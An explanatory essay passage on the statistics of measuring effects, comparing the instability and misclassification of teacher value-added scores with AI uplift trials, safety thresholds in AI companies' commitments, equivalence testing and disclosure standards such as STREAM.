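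Journals and readers also select for striking results. In an uplift study with 110 participants, the median size, an estimate has to reach about 0.37 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, about 18% of such trials will reach that threshold, and their estimates will average about 0.48, more than twice the true effect. If the other trials stay unpublished, even a careful review of the literature will greatly overstate how much AI helps.

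Findings of surprising harm are subject to the same selection. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers became famous partly because almost nobody expected it. A result that gets attention because it is extreme is more likely to be an overestimate than one that researchers would have reported whatever it showed.

The best protection against regression to the mean is to choose with one set of data and estimate with another. A company could use half of its test tasks to pick a model and the other half to measure how much time that model saves. Registering the main outcome in advance, as Active Site did, also helps. When fresh data would cost too much, shrinking all the estimates towards their average is a reasonable substitute, if there are enough estimates to judge how much the true effects vary.

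## The stability of estimates and the decisions that rest on them

A teacher's score may fall from one year to the next because the teacher was lucky the first year or taught worse the second. School officials who act on the scores need to know which cause is more common. AI companies have the same problem when two uplift studies disagree.

### How much teachers' scores change

In *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) studied maths teachers in five large Florida school districts. Teachers' scores in consecutive years correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools, where teachers have more pupils. Koedel and colleagues found a similar range across studies, from 0.18 to 0.64.

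McCaffrey and colleagues calculated what such correlations mean for rankings. The table shows where teachers in the top fifth one year would rank the next year. The first row shows what would happen by chance alone.

| Correlation | Top fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 12% | 5% | 1% |

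The results for the Florida teachers were close to the middle row. About a third of those in the top fifth stayed there, and about a tenth fell to the bottom fifth.

Much of the range in correlations comes from the choice of model. In the studies that Koedel and colleagues reviewed, lagged-score models that compare teachers across a district gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.64, while models that compare teachers only within schools gave 0.18 to 0.33.

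A more stable score isn't necessarily a more accurate one. If a district ranked teachers by their pupils' raw scores, the ranking would hardly change from year to year, because each school would keep getting the same kinds of children. In Florida, the lagged-score model gave the most stable scores. McCaffrey and colleagues suspected that this was partly because some teachers got stronger pupils every year, and adjusting for a single earlier test score didn't fully correct for that. A district that chose its model for stability could therefore choose the most biased one.

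### Separating noise from real change

A teacher's score in one year can be split into a lasting effect, a change specific to that year, and noise from the luck of individual pupils. If these have variances $V_L$, $V_Y$ and $V_N$, and are unrelated to each other, then

$$\text{correlation between years} = \frac{V_L}{V_L + V_Y + V_N}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{V_L + V_Y}{V_L + V_Y + V_N}$$

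Dividing the correlation by the reliability removes the noise:

$$\frac{\text{correlation between years}}{\text{reliability}} = \frac{V_L}{V_L + V_Y}$$

Dividing the correlation between teachers' scores in two years by the reliability of the scores gives the correlation between their true effects. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.5, the true effects have a correlation of 0.8. Only about 38% of the teachers in the top fifth by score would stay there the next year, but if we could rank teachers by their true effects, about 64% would.

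The critics' article *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* (2016) treats large jumps in scores as a sign that the models don't measure teaching well. Such jumps make the scores less useful, but an unbiased score with a reliability of 0.5 would also jump a lot.

In Florida, noise accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in teachers' value-added scores. Lasting teacher effects made up about half of the remaining variation in elementary schools and 70% in middle schools. The true effects therefore had year-to-year correlations of only about 0.5 and 0.7, so noise doesn't explain all of the instability.

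McCaffrey and colleagues think the remaining change reflects real changes in teachers' performance. That goes further than their data allow, because the year-specific part also includes the effects of a disruptive pupil, the conditions on test day, and whether the test covered what the teacher had emphasised. Changes in teachers' experience, qualifications and training explained less than 1% of this change in elementary schools and 2% to 7% in middle schools. Koedel and colleagues point out that researchers can't use ordinary school data to distinguish a genuinely good year from an error that affects the whole class. Testing the same material on several days would help them separate the two.

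Averaging over several years reduces both the noise and the year-specific changes. If the correlation between single years is $r$, the share of the variation in an $n$-year average that reflects lasting effects is

$$\frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of 0.4, this share rises from 0.40 for one year to 0.57 for two and 0.67 for three. In Florida, a three-year average would reach about 0.55 in elementary schools and 0.66 in middle schools. Each additional year adds less, and old scores become misleading if a teacher has gradually improved or declined.

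Defenders of value-added argue that a principal deciding whether to give a teacher a permanent job should consider how well one year's score predicts the teacher's whole career, rather than next year's score, which is itself a noisy measure of career performance. *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures* (Staiger and Kane, 2014) reports correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between one year's score and career performance among teachers with at least six years of scores. This fits the formula above, since the correlation between one year's score and the lasting effect is the square root of the correlation between years. A correlation of 0.4 between years therefore implies a correlation of 0.63 with the lasting effect.

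The argument is right for career decisions, but it doesn't address bias, which can also last a whole career. The sample also leaves out teachers who quit or lost their jobs early, which may matter for decisions about new teachers.

Another defence is that performance in other jobs is no more predictable. McCaffrey and colleagues report correlations of about 0.2 to 0.7 for salespeople, university faculty and baseball players over months or years. Even for textile workers paid by the piece, the correlation in output falls from 0.9 between one week and the next to about 0.55 over longer periods. However, a firm still benefits from revenue that a salesperson brings in by luck, whereas a school benefits much less from a lucky test score.

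### A different test or a different model

Rankings can also change when the year, the teacher and the pupils stay the same. According to *Value-Added Models (VAMs)*, John Papay found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.6 between the same teachers' scores based on different tests. J.R. Lockwood and colleagues had found in 2007 that two parts of a single maths test, one on procedures and one on problem solving, could produce very different estimates for the same teacher. Xiaoxia Newton and colleagues found in 2010 that high school teachers' rankings depended on the model and on which courses they taught.

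When reviewers reanalysed the *Los Angeles Times* ratings with a different model, only 46% of reading teachers and 60% of maths teachers stayed in the same category. Such changes can happen even when two models' scores are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, about a quarter of the teachers in the top fifth under one model would be outside it under the other.

Standard errors don't capture this kind of instability. Both models use the same pupils' scores, so a district with unlimited data would still have to choose between them. If one test rewards problem solving and another rewards speed at arithmetic, the difference between a teacher's two estimates may also be real, because a teacher can be good at teaching one and not the other.

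### Why two uplift studies can disagree

Results differ between uplift studies for similar reasons. Some of the difference is noise, but the studies may also have tested different people, tasks or AI systems, or allowed the control group different tools. Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in teachers' scores is noise when they have several years of scores for thousands of teachers, but they rarely have more than a few comparable uplift studies.

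METR's two trials with software developers are a good example. In the first, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, they took 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones. Noise alone could account for this, but it isn't a likely explanation. Dividing the second trial's results by the first's gives the change in AI's effect:

| Second trial compared with the first | Change in relative time with AI | Approximate 95% interval |
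|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −31% | −50% to −5% |
| New developers | −19% | −34% to −2% |

(The intervals treat the two trials as independent, which is not quite true for developers who took part in both.)

The change in results may not be due to better AI tools alone. The returning developers were the same people, but they had months more practice with AI, and they were the ten of the original 16 who agreed to take part again, for a third of the pay. The new developers differed in all these ways and also worked on some smaller and less mature projects, where AI may help more.

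Better tools are still a plausible cause, because the tasks that developers withheld from the second trial should have pushed the estimate in the other direction. But two trials can't separate this many explanations. To isolate the effect of the tools, METR would have had to randomly assign the same developers' tasks to the old tools, the new tools or no AI during the same period.

### What one trial says about the next

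An outside reanalysis of METR's first trial tried to estimate how much the results of similar trials might vary. It treated each trial's estimate as the sum of an average effect, a deviation specific to that trial, and noise:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average effect} + \text{trial's deviation} + \text{noise}$$

The analyst could estimate the size of the noise from METR's data, but not how much trials differ from each other, because there was only one trial. The analyst therefore took the figure for variation between trials from other fields, using 276 collections of medical trials and six collections of economic ones.

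The headline result was a 95% range from −55% to +193%, so AI could make tasks take less than half as long or almost three times as long. The analysis presents this as the range for repeated trials, but the numbers match its interval for the average effect over many trials, assuming that AI trials vary as much as the economic ones. A single new trial would vary more, with a range of about −71% to +351% under the same assumption. The narrowest range based on another field used the medical trials and runs from about −50% to +143%.

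METR's trial contributed little to the width of these ranges. Its own result fell by only one or two percentage points, and the probability that AI slows developers down on average was between 66% and 79%. The rest of the width depends on whether the effects of AI tools vary as much as those of drugs or economic policies. The analyst suspects they vary more, because AI can do some tasks entirely and barely help with others. The slow end of the range seems too pessimistic, though, because developers in METR's trial could stop using AI whenever they liked and probably wouldn't have kept using a tool that tripled the time their work took.

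The ranges also do not account for progress in AI, so they are not forecasts for current models. METR's published interval, from 2% to 39% longer, covers only the uncertainty about its own trial. Applying the result to other developers requires a wider interval, even if nobody knows exactly how wide.

### When the AI changes during a study

An AI company may replace a model halfway through a trial. If the old model saves 10% of working time and the new one saves 30%, a trial split evenly between them will measure a saving of about 20%. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the estimate is too high for the old model and too low for the new one.

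A model update distorts results more when researchers look at changes over time. If the saving rises from 10% to 30% after the update, people may appear to have learned to use the AI better. In a phased rollout, where later groups start with the newer model, those groups may appear to be more talented users.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix the model version for the whole study. This makes the treatment clear, but by the time the result appears, few people may still use that model. Researchers could instead allow updates, record their dates, and estimate the effect separately for each period, but this only works in a large trial. If 110 people take part, half before an update and half after it, the 95% interval for the difference between the two effects extends about 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the estimate,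 so the trial could miss even a large improvement.

Active Site allowed model updates because real users would also get the newest models. That was reasonable for a study of what novices could do in the summer of 2025, but it means the result can't be attributed to any one model. A study of a fixed version would be more useful to a company deciding whether to release a particular model.

### How often the scores misclassify teachers

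In *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models?*, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang calculated how often districts would make mistakes if they used value-added scores to identify unusual teachers. The error rate for comparing a teacher with the average was about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. With three years of data, about a quarter of truly average teachers would be wrongly singled out, and about a quarter of teachers who really differ from average by the amount the district cares about would be missed. The overall rates of false positives and false negatives were lower, at about 20% with one year and 10% with three, because many teachers are far enough from the cut-off that a moderate error wouldn't change their classification.

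Another way to see the problem is to ask what happens to teachers in the bottom tenth of a ranking. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between years is 0.4, this is what 100 such teachers would be like:

| Data used for the ranking | Truly in the bottom tenth | Truly better than average |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 41 | 9 |
| Average of three years | 58 | 1 |

Three years of data almost eliminate the worst mistakes, but about four in ten of the teachers singled out still don't belong in the bottom tenth. That estimate doesn't include any bias from how pupils are assigned to teachers.

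Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the decision achieves. McCaffrey and colleagues considered a district that gives permanent jobs only to the top three fifths of teachers. With perfect knowledge of teachers' lasting effects, this policy would improve the average retained teacher's effect by about 0.04 standard deviations of pupils' scores. Using one year's scores instead would lose 47% of that gain in elementary schools and 38% in middle schools, while using a two-year average would lose about a third in elementary schools and a quarter in middle schools. The policy would still help on average, but the gain is small for a rule that denies permanent jobs to two fifths of teachers.

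### The statisticians' statement and the replies

The American Statistical Association's 2014 statement covered these decisions as well as the statistics. According to *Value-Added Models (VAMs)*, the association warned that rankings can change substantially with a different model or test, and asked for measures of precision and a thorough check of how much the scores depend on the choice of model.

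Opponents of value-added cited the American Statistical Association's statement as a reason to keep the scores out of teachers' evaluations altogether. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* rejects that reading. SAS's *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) also denies that the statement was an attack on value-added. SAS sells EVAAS, one of the most widely used value-added systems, and said that its models largely followed the association's recommendations.

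In *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff argued that recent experiments and quasi-experiments had already addressed many of the association's concerns, including whether the scores measure causation or only correlation. *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* objected that the experiments had tested only comparisons within schools.

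The reply is strong on average bias, where the evidence from staff changes is good, but weaker on decisions based on the scores. Scores can predict average differences correctly and still misclassify a third of teachers because of noise. Chetty and his colleagues were more cautious than some of their supporters. They wanted research on whether the scores would become less accurate once jobs depended on them, and on how the scores compare with classroom observations and principals' evaluations.

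### The Houston case

Houston's school district used EVAAS scores in decisions about dismissing teachers. SAS treated its EVAAS software as a trade secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores or find out whether a data-entry mistake had affected them. Their union sued the district.

In May 2017, a federal judge allowed a trial on the main claim, that the district had denied teachers due process by giving them no real way to check their scores. One problem was that each teacher's score depended on the others, so correcting one mistake could change many teachers' results. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

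Under the ruling, a government may use an imperfect measure, but people who could lose their jobs must be able to challenge errors in it. The ruling did not find that value-added scores are invalid. An uplift estimate doesn't usually decide one person's job, so the legal argument doesn't apply to it, but an outsider still can't find a company's mistakes without seeing its data. METR's assessment of Anthropic has this weakness because the company removed most of the key evidence from it.

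### Safety thresholds that refer to uplift

AI companies have promised to add safeguards or delay a release if a model would help people cause serious harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, collected the wording of several of these commitments as of January 2026. OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, Anthropic to identifying whether its models "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google to tracking assistance with "high impact cyber attacks".

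These phrases don't define how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more definite because it refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, but people still disagree about whether the company has met it. A testable threshold has to specify the outcome, the people, the control condition, the size of the effect, and how sure the company must be. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, companies also use incompatible tasks and scoring criteria, so an effect that one company calls "significant" may be called "minor" by another.

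Vaccaro and colleagues propose a common measure, the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability and deserves the closest scrutiny.

An infinite ratio between the success rates with and without AI can easily be due to luck. If one of 50 people succeeds with AI and none of 50 succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, but a single success would fall in the AI group half the time even if AI made no difference. The results are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6% without AI. Even an accurate ratio doesn't show the scale of the danger. Raising success from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% are both fivefold increases,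 but the second adds a hundred times as many successes. Companies should report both success rates along with the ratio.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't show safety

A result is statistically significant if its confidence interval excludes no effect. For a safety decision, the relevant question is whether the interval excludes a dangerous effect. Here are four invented studies, judged against a threshold of a twofold increase in success:

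| Study | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.8 | No | Unclear |
| B | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
| D | 3.0 | 2.2 to 4.1 | Yes | No |

Studies A and B have the same estimate, but B is the safer result because only B rules out a doubling. Yet a company could describe A as finding "no significant uplift", which sounds more reassuring than B's "significant uplift". A company that looked only for significance would also have a reason to run small studies, which rarely produce significant results.

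Active Site's main interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, excludes a fivefold increase but not a twofold one. The trial could therefore support a claim of safety under one threshold but not another, so companies should set the threshold before they see the results.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects beyond limits set in advance. If only an increase in harm matters, researchers need to test only the upper limit. A claim of safety then requires evidence that any increase in harm is below that limit, which a small or careless study can't provide.

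These tests can require many people, especially when success is rare. Suppose a model has no effect and researchers want a 95% chance of ruling out, at the 5% level, that it doubles the success rate. They need roughly 105 people per group if 30% of the control group succeed, and about 640 per group if only 6.6% succeed, as in the Active Site trial.

### The costs of the two errors

A company can release a dangerous model because a study missed the danger, or hold back a harmless one because of a false alarm. Let $L$ be the cost of the first mistake and $D$ the cost of the second. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, holding it back has the lower expected cost when

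$$p > \frac{D}{D + L}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should hold the model back when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe model, a 5% probability of danger is enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a catastrophic danger does more harm than a false alarm, so researchers should plan for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, instead of the usual 80%. They also want lenient corrections for testing many outcomes at once, because strict ones can hide a real risk. The argument is convincing for biological weapons, especially since a delay is easier to reverse than a release. But false alarms do harm too, because safeguards that block dangerous biology also hinder vaccine research. The argument also doesn't apply to a firm deciding whether to buy coding assistants.

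For teachers, the balance is less clear. Goldhaber and Loeb (2013), in *What Do We Know About the Tradeoffs Associated with Teacher Misclassification*, point out that wrongly punishing good teachers hurts them and may also discourage capable people from entering the profession, while poor teachers whose scores are too high go on teaching badly. A stricter cut-off protects more pupils from poor teaching but wrongly punishes more good teachers, and statistics alone cannot determine how much weight each group deserves.

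### Guidelines for trials and reports

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for uplift studies. They cover whether a trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether others can check the work.

One proposal would require a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Chance alone would then produce a "significant" result in one study in 200 instead of one in 20. The slowdown METR reported would not have met this standard, because its confidence interval implies a P value of about 0.03. A stricter standard might have encouraged useful caution about a result that received so much attention.

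The stricter level makes real effects harder to detect. In a trial with 110 people and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the chance of a significant result falls from about 55% to 24%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers would need about 70% more people. This is the opposite of what Vaccaro and colleagues want for safety studies. A company could use the stricter level to dismiss a worrying result with a P value of 0.02.

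The two recommendations are compatible if researchers match the standard to the claim. That AI makes programmers faster is a new claim and needs strong evidence. So does the claim that a model is not dangerous, but a result that fails to reach the 0.005 level doesn't provide that evidence. The guidelines also call for effect sizes, confidence intervals and sensitivity analyses, which are more useful for both kinds of claim than any single cut-off.

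*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what AI companies should disclose about tests for dangerous capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows the standard states which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were active, how uncertain the results are, and what results would have shown that the model did or did not have a dangerous capability. It also describes notable disagreements about what the results mean. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the company should show them to an independent body, which provides a statement for the report.

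The first version of STREAM is for chemical and biological benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix. It also grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for openly describing a study that was far too small.

Such rules would have helped with some of the trouble over teachers' scores. If the *Los Angeles Times* had needed to publish its ratings under several reasonable models, readers would have seen how many teachers changed category from one model to another. STREAM's independent review partly addresses the problem in Houston, since an outside expert could have checked the calculations without making the software public. However, a teacher could not have learned from an expert's approval of the whole system whether someone had entered the wrong pupils in her class list.

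The rules would have done little about nonrandom assignment. Guidelines for randomised trials can't help a district without one, and most districts could not have assigned every class by lottery. Better reporting also would not have stopped lawmakers from attaching large consequences to small differences. By the time the American Statistical Association published its advice in 2014, more than 40 states already had evaluation policies in place.

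AI companies are in a similar position, because they were already citing uplift studies in decisions about their models when these guidelines appeared, and neither set of rules is binding. The most valuable step they could take now is to state in advance what result would change their minds, as STREAM already recommends for benchmark reports. For an uplift study, that means publishing, before the trial begins, the largest effect the company would accept.
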